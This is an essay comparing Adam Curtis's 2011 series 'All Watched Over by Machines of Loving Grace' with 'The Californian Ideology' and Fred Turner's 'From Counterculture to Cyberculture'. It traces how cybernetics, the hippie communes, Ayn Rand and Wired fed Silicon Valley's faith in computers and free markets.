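# Adam Curtis's account of cybernetics and Silicon Valley, compared with Fred Turner's history and "The Californian Ideology"

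## What are the three accounts, and how are they connected?

The British filmmaker Adam Curtis wrote, directed and narrated *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a documentary in three hour-long parts that BBC Two broadcast on 23 May, 30 May and 6 June 2011. Its subject is the belief that if computers connected enough individuals to one another, society would keep itself in order and would need little or no politics. This belief took hold in the 1990s, above all in Silicon Valley. Curtis thinks it is false, and traces it to cybernetics (a science of control that dates from the 1940s), the hippie communes of the 1960s, and the novelist Ayn Rand, whose philosophy, Objectivism, holds rational self-interest to be the highest moral aim and favours unregulated capitalism.

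Two earlier works cover much of the same ground. In 1995 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster in London, attacked the same belief in a short polemic, "The Californian Ideology". Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford University, published *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), a scholarly history of the people who did most to attach hippie ideals to computers. All four authors are sceptical of the belief and look for its origins in California, but they disagree about who put it together and why it lasted.

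### The poem and the series

Curtis took his title, *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, from a poem by the San Francisco writer Richard Brautigan. The Communication Company, a small press in the same city, mimeographed the poem in 1967. In April of that year it also published a collection with the same title and gave away all 1,500 copies, according to the page of that name in American Dust, an online bibliography of Brautigan's work. The poem has three short stanzas. The first imagines a "cybernetic meadow" shared by mammals and computers, and the second a forest where deer stroll past computers as if they were flowers. The third imagines a "cybernetic ecology" in which people no longer have to work and have returned to live among the animals, while machines look after everyone.

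The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948. It is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses information about its output to adjust itself. The usual example is a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature, turns the heating on when the room is colder than that, and turns it off when the room has warmed up. This keeps the temperature close to 20 without anyone having to operate the heating.

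Wiener's readers carried this reasoning over to ecosystems, economies and societies. From there it is a short step to the self-organising network, a set of connected people, organisms or machines that supposedly reach order without anyone in command. (Somebody did choose the 20 degrees, of course. Much of Curtis's complaint is that talk of self-regulation makes it easy to forget whoever has a hand on the dial.)

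Readers have never agreed on whether Brautigan meant his poem sincerely. Robert Gangewere, who included it in a 1972 anthology of writing about the American environment, said that American poets seldom portray technology and nature in harmony. He thought the poem unusually optimistic, "unless the reader detects irony", in which case it was another anti-technological poem. The text allows either reading. Each stanza begins with an impatient aside in brackets, and the last, "(it has to be!)", could come from a believer or from someone imitating one.

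In *From Satori to Silicon Valley* (2000), Theodore Roszak, a historian of the counterculture, read Brautigan's poem as sincere. The counterculture was a loose movement of young Americans in the 1960s and 1970s who rejected mainstream institutions and ways of life. Roszak thought the poem perfectly captured a common wish among them to have the most advanced technology and also return to nature. The critic Rick Poynor also read the poem as sincere, and called it prophetic, in *A Dream World Made by Machines* (2011), his Design Observer review of Curtis's first episode. Claude Hayward, a co-founder of the Communication Company, remembered that the poem had suited his circle's optimism about computers.

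How readers understood the poem matters more to a history of the belief than what Brautigan intended. Roszak describes a Bay Area group that set out in the 1970s to put free computer terminals in public places, including a Berkeley record shop, as an open bulletin board. Their parent company was called Loving Grace Cybernetics. The name suggests that some people took the poem as something like a programme, but it is weak evidence, since hobbyists of the same period called another venture Kentucky Fried Computers. Curtis treats the poem as an expression of the dream, and in episode 2 he plays a recording of Brautigan reading it.

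By 2011 Curtis had a following for long historical films about ideas and power. Popova (2012), in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, lists *The Century of the Self*, *The Power of Nightmares* and *The Trap* among them. He makes them for a general television audience, using archive footage, pop music, interviews and his own narration. He summarised the new series in a three-minute trailer, which Design Observer transcribed. In its on-screen text, he describes people's dream that systems in nature, human society and capitalism could stabilise themselves through feedback, without politics or "the old hierarchies of power", and then objects that "power hasn't gone away".

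Episode 1 of *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, "Love and Power", pairs Rand's small circle of disciples in the 1950s with the Silicon Valley entrepreneurs of the 1990s, many of whom were also her disciples, according to the BBC's synopsis. The link between the two groups is Alan Greenspan, a member of Rand's circle who later ran the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and came to think that computers had made capitalism stable. Curtis follows that belief through the Asian financial crisis of 1997 to the crash of 2008. Episode 2, "The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts", is about the idea of nature as a self-regulating ecosystem, described in the BBC's synopsis as a "machine fantasy". Curtis tells how scientists carried cybernetic ideas into ecology, how communes tried to live as networks without leaders, and how later ecologists failed to find the balance that the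 theory required. Episode 3, "The Monkey in the Machine and the Machine in the Monkey", is about the biologist William Hamilton and the chemist George Price, who explained behaviour from the point of view of the gene. Curtis intercuts their lives with colonial rule and war in the Congo and Rwanda. This episode has little bearing on Silicon Valley's politics, so the comparison with the two earlier works draws on episodes 1 and 2.

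### A polemic for a master's course

In 1995 Barbrook and Cameron were setting up a master's course in hypermedia studies, the design and theory of interactive digital media. They wrote "The Californian Ideology" partly to work out why the course shouldn't just copy what came from the American West Coast. In *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), an interview in an academic journal, Barbrook cheerfully admits that the stirring passages about "digital artisans" at the end of the essay were there to recruit students.

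They hoped to recruit London's early internet designers and programmers, who puzzled Cameron. These people read the left-leaning *Guardian* and opposed privatising the health service, but when they talked about the internet, they repeated the free-market doctrine of *Wired*, the San Francisco magazine that had been celebrating the digital revolution since 1993. The essay was an attempt to argue them out of that doctrine.

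Barbrook and Cameron used the term "Californian Ideology" for a mix of hippie libertarianism, free-market economics and faith in technology. Technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society along a path that politics cannot much alter, held the mix together. They modeled the name on Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*. Barbrook explained that Marx and Engels meant Young Hegelian politics could only have appeared in Germany, not that every German in the 1840s was a Young Hegelian. In the same way, he told Schneider, this particular "mashing together of hippiedom and neoliberalism" could only have happened in 1990s California, and not in Boston.

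"The Californian Ideology" came out in September 1995 in *Mute*, a London arts and politics magazine edited by friends of Barbrook and Cameron. Barbrook passed it to people he knew at Nettime, a largely European mailing list, where he says it "took off like a rocket". The two lecturers needed an academic publication, so they published a revised version in the journal *Science as Culture* in 1996. Many Nettime subscribers praised the essay as an anti-American tract, which annoyed Barbrook and Cameron because they had made a point of praising California's do-it-yourself culture.

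Twenty years later the Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam reissued "The Californian Ideology" in Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), with a blurb that calls it the "iconic text of the first wave of Net criticism". A publisher's blurb is weak evidence of the essay's standing, but Barbrook also met a student at a Californian university who had written a term paper on it, and discovered that it was on the reading list there.

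### Turner's history

Turner took up the subject because he was baffled by *Wired*, which he first saw after moving to San Diego in 1996 to take a doctorate. He had been a journalist in Boston and had written a book about how Americans remembered the Vietnam War. In *From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene* (Turner and Jandrić, 2015), he recalls that the magazine was printed in psychedelic pinks and yellows, and that in it a hero of the 1960s was promoting computers as tools of countercultural change. To the protesters of the Vietnam years, computers had stood for everything inhuman about the military state. In 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley had hung punched computer cards around their necks, and one wore a sign asking the university not to "fold, bend, spindle or mutilate" him. Turner wondered how the same machine could stand for personal freedom thirty years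 later.

To find out, he traced the writers around *Wired* back and found that many had come together at one late-1960s publication, the *Whole Earth Catalog*. The University of Chicago Press published the resulting 354-page book. It is primarily a work of scholarship and won several academic prizes in communication and media studies.

The hero in the magazine was Stewart Brand, who had founded the *Catalog*. Brand was born in 1938, studied biology at Stanford and served two years in the army, spending his weekend leaves with artists in New York, many of whom were reading Wiener. In 1968 he started the *Catalog* for people leaving the cities to found communes. It offered fringed deerskin jackets and geodesic domes alongside Wiener's books and the latest Hewlett-Packard calculators. The literary agent John Brockman, who visited that year, remembers that he and Brand sat reading and underlining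 a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* while Brand's wife Lois spent the whole day on the layout. He describes the visit in his introduction to Turner's *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture* (2006), a chapter of Turner's book published online. The 1971 edition of the *Catalog* was a bestseller and won a National Book Award. In 1985 Brand brought much the same mix of people together on the WELL, an early online forum, and in 1993 he and his associates helped to create *Wired*. Turner calls these people and their publications the Whole Earth network.

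Turner found two countercultures, though he had assumed there was only one, which opposed the war and favoured drugs and rock music. The New Left sought change through political action, such as marches and organising. Other young people, whom Turner named the New Communalists, thought politics was bankrupt and put their hopes in changed consciousness, small-scale tools and communes. He explains the difference to Jandrić using today's internet. Someone with a New Left view asks how a website exposes its users to monitoring by companies and then tries to change the law, while someone with a New Communalist view changes their own surroundings and expects the rest of the world to follow.

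Turner's main claim depends on that division. He argues that the New Communalists took up technology and enterprise early and willingly. Many writers have held that business and the state took over the ideals of the 1960s and used them for their own ends. Turner grants that this is partly true, but says it misdescribes the New Communalists.

### Shared witnesses

The three works are more closely connected than their dates suggest. Curtis interviews Turner in episode 2, and two leading figures from Turner's book also appear in the series. Brand is in episodes 1 and 2, and Kevin Kelly, who was executive editor of *Wired*, is in episode 1.

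Curtis took the phrase "Californian Ideology" from Barbrook and Cameron's essay. In the closing narration of episode 1, which Popova quotes, he says that the original promise of the "Californian Ideology" was liberation from all the old forms of political control, and that people now feel like helpless components in a system they cannot change. Neither Barbrook nor Cameron is interviewed in the episode. Barbrook has said that he was "a bit miffed" the first time he saw a writer use the term without mentioning the essay, but then decided that this was a sign of success.

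Barbrook has in turn praised Turner. He told Schneider that he and Cameron had told the story with a "broad brush", whereas Turner showed in much finer detail that the editors of *Wired* came out of a communal movement "that was never on the left". Barbrook was deferring to a later and better-researched book, and his praise adds no new evidence for what Turner found.

Episode 2 and Turner's book give much the same account of cybernetics and the communes, but they are only partly independent sources. Turner's book had been in print for five years when Curtis featured him in the film, so Curtis could easily have repeated any mistake Turner had made about the communes. The film can confirm the book only where Curtis relied on evidence that could have led him to a different conclusion. He had some such evidence, because he also interviewed two former commune members, Molly Hollenbach and Randall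 Gibson, whose memories are evidence in their own right.

The same caution applies to the ecological half of the episode. Peder Anker, a historian of ecology, announced in *My Interview in Adam Curtis' BBC TV Documentary* (2011) that he appeared in it. *The Ecosystem Myth* (2011), a blog post published the day after the broadcast, pointed out that Anker had already made Curtis's connection between ecology and empire in a 2001 book. Curtis was right to consult historians, and the episode is sounder because he did.

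Barbrook and Cameron, by contrast, published "The Californian Ideology" eleven years before Turner's book, so they cannot have relied on it. Agreement between the essay and the book is therefore stronger evidence, although both started from *Wired* and the essay was well known by the time Turner wrote.

Turner's interview in Curtis's series does not mean that he endorses its argument. He did not write Curtis's narration, and he appears only in episode 2, while the argument about Rand is in episode 1. Turner does not mention Rand when he gives his own explanation in the introduction to his book.

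## Where did Silicon Valley's faith in computers and free markets come from?

Curtis begins his answer with Ayn Rand. "The Californian Ideology" begins with hippies and free-market conservatives, who were enemies in the 1960s but somehow shared a creed by the 1990s. Turner thinks the hippies who mattered most had little quarrel with business in the first place.

### Ayn Rand and the New Economy

In 1950s New York, a group of Rand's admirers met to discuss her work. They called themselves the Collective as a joke, because Rand detested collectivism. Alan Greenspan, then a business economist, was a member. Critics savaged Rand's novels, including *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), in which individual enterprise defeats state intervention. The group fell apart after Rand's affair with another member, Nathaniel Branden, ended badly, but Greenspan stayed loyal to her.

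There is good evidence that Greenspan sincerely admired Rand. Jennifer Burns, a historian, describes in *The Root of All Good* (2011) a leaflet that his firm, Townsend-Greenspan, sent to its clients and staff in November 1959. It contained a speech from *Atlas Shrugged* on the moral significance of money, and the firm added that "we wish we had written it". Burns calls the mailing unremarkable by the standards of 1950s business culture.

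Episode 1 follows Greenspan to Washington, where he ran the Federal Reserve from 1987. In Curtis's telling, he visited Bill Clinton after the 1992 election and persuaded him to intervene less in the economy and let markets manage themselves. Computers were supposed to make this safe, because financial firms could use them to predict and hedge risks. They were also supposed to raise productivity dramatically, and people called the result the "New Economy".

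By 1996 profits were rising, but the productivity figures weren't. Greenspan worried that a speculative bubble was forming, and politicians on all sides attacked him for it. He then decided that computers were producing efficiencies that his data missed. According to the episode synopsis in TheTVDB's *Love and Power* (2017), he compared the new, stable capitalism to "a New Planet". A disciple of Rand might well have found his conclusion about computers attractive, but so might any central banker under attack for spoiling a boom. After the crash of 2008, Greenspan admitted to a flaw in his thinking about unregulated financial markets, and a reviewer in The Spectator wondered whether he had done more than anyone to undermine Rand's ideas.

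Greenspan made his career in New York and Washington, so Curtis needs separate evidence that Rand influenced Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs. He interviews two entrepreneurs from the 1990s, John McCaskey and Kevin O'Connor. Times Higher Education's *TV review* of the series reports that Rand became a cult figure among the pioneers of computing, who named their children after her. Stories like these can show that she had devoted readers in the Valley, but not how many she had, or whether they took their politics from her or liked her because she already agreed with them.

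Some later evidence points the same way. In *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Our Opinions Are Correct, a presenter reports that Rand is the Valley's favourite science fiction author "by a huge margin". Metro Silicon Valley's *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley* mentions a 2016 report that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation had given money to the Ayn Rand Institute. But neither shows that Rand shaped the Valley's beliefs in 1995. The day after the first broadcast, Mark Vernon complained on his blog of "Too much conspiracy. Not enough linkage", which is a fair criticism of the Valley half of the episode.

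In his closing narration, which Popova quotes, Curtis also links Rand to the "Californian Ideology", saying it promised that people would become "Randian heroes in control of our own destiny". The term comes from Barbrook and Cameron's essay of the same name, which does not name Rand in the text printed in *The Internet Revolution*. The novelists they mention in connection with the free-market future are Asimov and Robert Heinlein, whose books they describe as full of space traders, genius scientists and other rugged individualists.

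The omission is only weak evidence against Curtis, because two lecturers in London could easily have overlooked Rand. In *Richard Barbrook on libertarianism, neoliberalism and "Californian Ideology"*, a Flux podcast interview (2023), Matthew Sheffield brought up Rand's American fans, and Barbrook replied that she had "never really had a constituency" in Europe. The big influence on free-market politics there in the 1980s was the economist Friedrich von Hayek, whose *The Road to Serfdom* was a favourite of Margaret Thatcher's.

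### Hippies, the New Right and the "virtual class"

Barbrook and Cameron's "The Californian Ideology" begins its history on 15 May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police to clear hippie protesters out of People's Park in Berkeley. In the riot that followed, one man was shot dead and another 128 people needed hospital treatment. Reagan's side supported private enterprise and the war in Vietnam, while the hippies wanted social revolution at home and an end to wars of expansion abroad. The essay says that less than thirty years later, "squares and hippies" had together created the Californian Ideology.

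Barbrook and Cameron argue that they could do so because each side expected computers to bring about the future it wanted. Many hippies had read the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan and looked forward to an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without censorship and big business and big government would lose their power. The New Right, the free-market conservatives of Reagan's time and after, looked forward to an "electronic marketplace", where competition would replace monopolies and regulation.

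These are different societies, and people would eventually have to choose between them. Technological determinism made the choice seem unnecessary. If computers were going to free everyone regardless of what people did, a person could believe in both futures and criticise neither. It also helped that both sides disliked the government. The New Left resented it for funding the arms industry, and the New Right resented it for interfering with markets.

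This mixture appealed most to engineers, programmers, game developers and other skilled workers in computing and the media. Barbrook and Cameron call them the "virtual class", a term from Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein's *Data Trash* (1994). A programmer on a fixed-term contract in 1995 might be well paid, choose her own hours and dress as she liked, but still have no job when the contract ended. She depended on the market and resented being told what to do. Believers in the Californian Ideology turned her situation into a principle. They held that people were free in the market and that anyone who wanted to regulate it was a threat.

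Barbrook and Cameron call *Wired* this class's "monthly bible". They particularly object to an argument they attribute to its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, that the "invisible hand" of the market and Darwinian evolution are the same thing. On that view, a government that regulates the internet is interfering with a natural process.

"The Californian Ideology" also attributes the mixture to the defeat of the 1960s radical movements. In its account, state repression and commercial co-option ended those movements, and the virtual class kept the cultural freedoms the hippies had won but gave up trying to change society. This is a plausible account of why contract programmers in 1995 might have liked what they read in *Wired*, but it explains much less about how the ideas got into the magazine.

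### Jefferson's slaves

Admirers of both the agora and the marketplace promised a "Jeffersonian democracy" online. Thomas Jefferson thought that widespread ownership of property would protect people from authoritarian government, and proposed giving every American at least 50 acres. He also owned nearly 200 slaves, which Barbrook and Cameron saw as more than a personal failing because the freedom of white Americans like him depended on slave labour. Jefferson fitted his house with gadgets, including a dumb waiter that brought food up from the kitchen so he didn't have to see the slaves who prepared it.

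"The Californian Ideology" draws a parallel with California in the 1990s, where well-paid professionals lived in guarded suburbs and depended on poorer, mostly darker-skinned people to assemble microchips, pick crops and look after children. Barbrook and Cameron write that the recent riots in Los Angeles had made white Californians afraid that this underclass would rebel. They also write that the search for artificial intelligence expressed a wish for slaves who would never rebel.

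Gary Kamiya, writing in the online magazine *Salon* in January 1997, thought the main points of "The Californian Ideology" were valid, but he mocked its "ludicrous academic-Marxist claim" that high-tech libertarianism was a revival of racism. He was right about the robots, because the essay offers a comparison with Asimov's novels but no evidence about the motives of anyone who worked on AI. The essay's point about labour doesn't depend on motives, since a programmer with no racial feeling could still overlook the people who made her computer.

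The essay's mockery of Jefferson caused the most offence. Barbrook told Schneider in 2023 that it had "really annoyed" Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, and Howard Rheingold, a writer on online communities. He added that pointing out that Jefferson owned slaves was now "not controversial at all". That's true, but it doesn't answer Kamiya, who objected to the argument that Barbrook and Cameron based on this fact.

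### Turner and the people in between

In *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology*, an essay on the first Hackers' Conference, Turner finds Barbrook and Cameron useful on how utopian talk helped people live with the contradictions of high-tech work. But he objects that they treat class as the source of the ideology and so never explain how computers and utopian hopes came together. The two had no necessary connection, so particular people must have connected them, and a historian should be able to find out who they were and where they did it.

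Turner's example is the hackers' conference. In 1983 a publisher gave Stewart Brand a $1.3 million advance for a *Whole Earth Software Catalog*, though he had had only brief contact with the computer industry. Then he and Kelly read *Hackers* (1984), in which the journalist Steven Levy argued that three generations of programmers had shared a "hacker ethic". It included the principles that all information should be free and that authority should be mistrusted. Brand and Kelly invited the three generations to spend a weekend at Fort Cronkhite, an old army post north of San Francisco, and about 150 people came.

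The hackers argued about money, because by 1984 software had become a business. Free information had suited everyone when programmers mostly shared their work. Richard Greenblatt, one of the early hackers at MIT, thought that programmers must always make their source code freely available. Robert Woodhead would give away the tools he used to make games, but not the games, because "that's my soul in that product". Bill Atkinson, a designer of the Macintosh, defended a company's right to keep its code to itself. They didn't settle the argument, but Turner found that they could agree that it was valuable to be a hacker. In practice, a hacker now meant the kind of person Brand would invite, which could include someone who sold software and kept the code secret.

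Several journalists repeated a remark by Ted Nelson, one of the guests, that the event was "the Woodstock of the computer elite", and one described Brand as a long-time supporter of hackers. Within a few years, the press went from describing hackers as antisocial and possibly criminal to describing them as cultural rebels with a product to sell. Turner presents this small episode as only one among many, but it shows a group of named people adjusting an ideal to fit a market, which the idea of a virtual class leaves out.

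*Wired* connected Brand's circle with the New Right. In 1993 Peter Schwartz, Brand's colleague at the consultancy Global Business Network, interviewed the futurist Alvin Toffler and his wife Heidi for the magazine. The Tofflers were close advisers to Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House after leading the Republicans to victory in the 1994 congressional elections. Esther Dyson, a *Wired* contributor, worked with the Tofflers on a manifesto for a free market in cyberspace, and in August 1995 she interviewed Gingrich for *Wired* under the headline "Friend and Foe". "The Californian Ideology" cites all these articles in its footnotes and treats them as a sign that the free-market half of a hybrid faith was becoming dominant.

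Turner traces the Web's libertarianism, with its emphasis on deregulation and individual responsibility, back to the New Communalists, who had turned away from politics in the 1960s. If he is right, left and right merged much less than "The Californian Ideology" suggests. Brand already trusted tools, enterprise and self-reliant individuals more than he trusted governments, and by 1995 so did a powerful group of Republicans. He therefore didn't have to give up socialism to appear in the same magazine as Gingrich.

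The essay misses this because it treats the hippies and the New Left as more or less one movement. Brand appears only in a footnote, as a man who once drove the bus for the Merry Pranksters, a group of LSD enthusiasts, and now wrote for *Wired*. Its main representative of the New Left tradition is Rheingold, whose book *The Virtual Community* grew out of his time on the WELL, Brand's forum.

Barbrook, who accepts Turner's correction, told Schneider that the *Whole Earth Catalog* contained nothing about the invasion of Vietnam or trade unions, and very little about feminism.

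But the two countercultures sometimes overlapped. Thomas Streeter (1999), in *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, notes that many prominent figures in computer culture first became interested in politics while protesting against the Vietnam War, and that the Black Panthers guest-edited a 1974 issue of *CoEvolution Quarterly*, the magazine Brand started after the *Catalog*. Turner's correction works best for the people who made *Wired*. Barbrook and Cameron's picture of radicals who took up computers as a political cause better fits some of the Bay Area's hobbyists.

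### Romantics and dissenters

Streeter, a sociologist at the University of Vermont, largely accepted that the counterculture had fused with free-market politics, but he wanted to know why people found the result exciting. It is hard to imagine anyone being thrilled by the individual of economic theory, who weighs costs against pleasures. Computer enthusiasts instead admired a Romantic individual, an explorer who expresses and remakes himself.

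Streeter's main example is Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" and wrote *Computer Lib* (1974), a book modelled on the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Nelson spent decades on Xanadu, a system of linked documents that he named after the pleasure palace in Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan". Xanadu was meant to pay authors automatically. If one writer quoted a paragraph of another's work, everyone who read the quotation would pay the original author a small royalty, without going through a publisher or library.

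This is a plan for a perfect market in ideas, but Nelson wanted it mainly because he thought it was fair, not for profit. He distrusted both corporations and government, and hoped to fund the system through what he called "the byways of the private enterprise system". Bill Gates also told hobbyists in the 1970s that they should pay for software, but he was making an ordinary business case with no countercultural glamour. Xanadu never worked as Nelson promised. Streeter suspects that tracking every alteration and payment would have overwhelmed the computers, and says that the scheme left out the institutions and history that any real market depends on.

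He also thinks the Romantic picture affected policy. The internet had developed in universities, with much help from public money and shared work. When it began to grow quickly in the early 1990s, *Wired* and its allies described it as a frontier that bold entrepreneurs had opened up. Policymakers came to accept that story and then argued about how to commercialise the network, but rarely about whether to do so.

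Streeter's argument explains Rand's following in the Valley better than Curtis does. The UW Oshkosh library description of the episode *Love and Power* refers to her "heroic individualism", and her best-known heroes are an architect and an inventor whom lesser people try to hold back. An engineer who already saw himself as such a hero would have enjoyed *Atlas Shrugged*. Rand may have given such people a vocabulary and much encouragement, but they could have picked up the same attitude from Nelson, Heinlein or the *Catalog*.

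It is unclear how many people in the industry held these beliefs. David Hudson, of the website Rewired, generally agreed with Barbrook and Cameron, but in June 1996 he objected that they had treated *Wired*'s position as everyone's, whereas he saw many ideologies at work. Barbrook's explanation of the essay's title does not show how much of the virtual class believed what it read.

Barbrook has even provided some evidence for Hudson's side. He told Sheffield that he greatly admired *Processed World*, an earlier magazine that people in and around Silicon Valley had produced after reading Marx. He told Schneider that his own London students all voted Labour. Hudson's objection also applies to Turner, who began with *Wired* and worked backwards, and to Curtis, who interviewed Brand, Kelly and Schwartz. All three accounts are more reliable on the beliefs of the industry's most prominent spokesmen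 than on those of its workers.

### Crypto and AI

The ideology seemed to be in retreat for a while during Donald Trump's first term, according to Tech Policy Press' *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*. In 2023, Barbrook told Schneider why he expected it to keep coming back. A new technology begins with small groups of enthusiasts, he explained, and it is hard at first to tell those who want to change the world from those who want to get rich. Later the work becomes routine employment, and people start to join unions. He said app development had already gone that way, while in cryptocurrency and AI the ideology was reproducing itself with a new "mish-mash of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs".

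AI is an awkward example of the Californian Ideology for Barbrook. In his interview with Schneider, he called self-driving cars about as far from that ideology as you can get, because they need so much computing power that only a big corporation can develop them. The largest AI models need similar amounts. When Schneider suggested that a corporation might pass its project off as something else, Barbrook agreed that this was "the next step". He pointed out that Jeff Bezos could have started Amazon in an office block, but used a garage because Apple had started in one.

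Barbrook saw signs that free-market globalisation was coming to an end, because magazines on the left and right were praising state planning. He did not expect the ideology to disappear before the economic conditions behind it did. The American government had just rescued the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, and he observed that venture capitalists who avoided taxes and flouted regulations had urgently needed the state's help.

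## What did cybernetics and the communes contribute?

Curtis and Turner both think the hippies learned from cybernetics to imagine order without anyone in command. They disagree about what kind of theory cybernetics was and how much the communes added to it.

### Curtis's chain

Episode 2 opens with the botanist Arthur Tansley, who coined the word "ecosystem" in 1935. It then introduces cybernetics through Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who thought feedback loops regulated every kind of network. The ecologists Howard and Eugene Odum, who were brothers, applied this idea to nature. Howard collected data from real ecosystems and built electronic circuits to simulate them, and Eugene extended the results to the whole of ecology. Scientists came to assume that nature tends towards balance.

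Curtis then turns to the designer Buckminster Fuller and his geodesic dome, a shell made of many light struts. Each strut is weak, but the dome is strong because the struts brace one another. The American military used these domes to cover its radar stations in the Arctic, and in the 1960s hippies lived in them. Curtis says the communes also borrowed the dome's principle. Their members saw themselves as nodes in a network with nobody in charge, and tried to use feedback to keep the group stable.

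In December 1968 Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute demonstrated a networked computer with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, and Stewart Brand filmed it. According to Curtis, Brand believed that such machines would free people as individuals, much as the communes were supposed to.

Some of these links are firmer than others. Brand filmed Engelbart, and many communes built domes, but people can build a dome for shelter without taking it as a model of society. Curtis also needs to show how ideas from ecology could have reached the hippies, and Turner's research on Brand provides one route.

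### Turner's chain

In 1957 Brand, a nineteen-year-old student at Stanford, worried in his diary that a Soviet invasion would make him "a gear with its place on a certain axle of the Communist machine". According to Turner, he was also afraid of growing up to work in a grey American bureaucracy. He found an alternative to the order the Kremlin imposed by force from above in a biology class taught by Paul Ehrlich, later famous for *The Population Bomb*. In Ehrlich's ecosystems, order came from evolutionary forces at work in the life of every individual.

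The BBC's summary of *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts* describes cybernetics as a theory that treats people as "components - cogs - in a system". But Brand was drawn to systems thinking because he thought it would save him from becoming a cog. Curtis could reply that Brand was mistaken, but a history of that belief also has to explain why systems thinking felt liberating.

Turner's account starts in the 1940s, with how scientists worked during the war. At MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, researchers moved between disciplines and collaborated freely. Cybernetics gave such researchers a common language, which could describe an anti-aircraft gunner and his gun as parts of one system. Turner told Jandrić that fear of losing the war, and later of falling behind the Soviet Union, did as much as the theory to bring the disciplines together.

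Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) discussed how societies could avoid becoming authoritarian. In an interview with Alexandre (2014), *From Mass Media to the Digital Revolution*, Turner says that networks "have been political since the beginning". Many Americans blamed Hitler's rise on broadcasting from one speaker to millions, so a network in which individuals sought feedback from each other seemed like a democratic alternative.

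Brand came across Wiener's books at USCO, a group of artists who lived in an old church north of New York. He worked with them on and off between 1963 and 1966. They combined mysticism and LSD with strobe lights, tape decks and slide projectors, and also read Fuller. In *Ideas and Integrities* (1963), Fuller had described a "Comprehensive Designer" who would study the information and inventions of industry and the military without joining either, and turn them to peaceful uses. Brand wrote in the first *Whole Earth Catalog* that Fuller's insights had "initiated" it. The *Catalog*'s core staff worked together off and on for the next thirty years, on projects including the WELL and later *Wired*.

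### Did the hippies bring us computing?

Turner complains that reviewers praised his book for showing "how the hippies brought us computing". Technoccult's *How Silicon Valley's Hippie Roots Led to Its Modern Elitism* quotes him as replying that the research world that produced computing "also brought us the counterculture". The hippies' contribution, he says, was to make computers "culturally cool".

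The BBC's summary seems to reverse this order, since it says that the idea of the self-organising network "emerged out of the hippie communes" and from countercultural computer scientists. But the summary is about a belief, not hardware, and it also says that scientists had projected cybernetic ideas on to nature in the 1950s. Curtis therefore also puts the research first. If Turner is right, Curtis's mistake is to treat the communes as the source of the political hope. Wiener and his colleagues already had that hope in the 1940s, and Brand was reading Wiener before the main wave of commune-building began in 1966.

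Engelbart's demonstration fits Turner's version well. Engineers at a research institute built the machine with government money, and the hippie operated a camera. Turner makes a similar point about the novelist Ken Kesey's road trips, which people retold as stories about heroic individuals and amazing vehicles, leaving out the highway system that Eisenhower's government had built.

But influence also ran from the hippies to the engineers. Turner told Alexandre that the first library at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, whose work became the basis of the Macintosh's interface, contained only books the *Catalog* had advertised. The psychologist who supervised Brand's first LSD trip in 1962 later spent several months at Engelbart's laboratory. By the 1970s engineers and hippies in the Bay Area were reading many of the same books, and it is hard to say who was influencing whom.

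Turner's evidence is also much better for Brand, who kept a useful diary, than for the hundreds of thousands of people who joined communes. Timothy Miller, in *The Roots of the 1960s Communal Revival*, calls the standard explanation of the communes' origins "oddly misguided". He stresses their debt to an older American tradition of communal living, which owed nothing to Wiener. Turner notices that men on the communes dressed like cowboys and women like homesteaders, and thinks they were acting out old beliefs about the frontier. Cybernetics gave some communes a way to describe what they were doing, but people had other reasons to move to the country.

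### A theory of control?

In his opening narration to episode 2, Curtis calls self-organisation "the dream of the machines" and says that it reflects how machines are organised. Brand took almost the opposite view in *Both Sides of the Necessary Paradox*, an essay in his 1974 book on cybernetics, where he wrote that the subject had little to do with machines and "mostly to do with life". For Curtis, Brand's view is the problem, because it is what someone who had mistaken a machine for life would believe.

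Historians have made it harder to treat cybernetics as one theory. Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), describes a field whose founders disagreed about what it covered, and whose ideas changed as engineers, biologists and anthropologists took them up. Wiener doubted that the mathematics would work on societies. In *Cybernetics* he also rejected the belief that free competition makes a market regulate itself, which puts him on Curtis's side of the argument about the New Economy.

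Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) is a more direct challenge to the BBC summary's description of the theory as "static". Pickering studied British cyberneticians, among them the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who built a machine called the homeostat in 1948. It had four connected units, and if one was pushed outside its limits, it changed its own settings at random until the whole machine settled down. Ashby was still looking for stability, as Curtis would expect, but his machine reached it by changing itself. Pickering thinks these researchers saw the world as too complex to know fully and always likely to surprise them. Thomas Swann's thesis draws on another British cybernetician, the management theorist Stafford Beer. Swann interprets cybernetic "control" as self-organisation and uses it to understand radical left-wing movements.

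Curtis's charge fits Forrester better, though not quite in the way the summary suggests. In the early 1970s Forrester made a feedback model of the whole world for the Club of Rome, a think tank. The model predicted collapse, which shows that a feedback system doesn't have to settle into balance. But Bright Green's review of the episode points out that the model had no feedback loop for changing the economic system. Population and pollution could rise and fall while the institutions stayed the same. Environmentalists made this objection at the time, and Curtis reports it.

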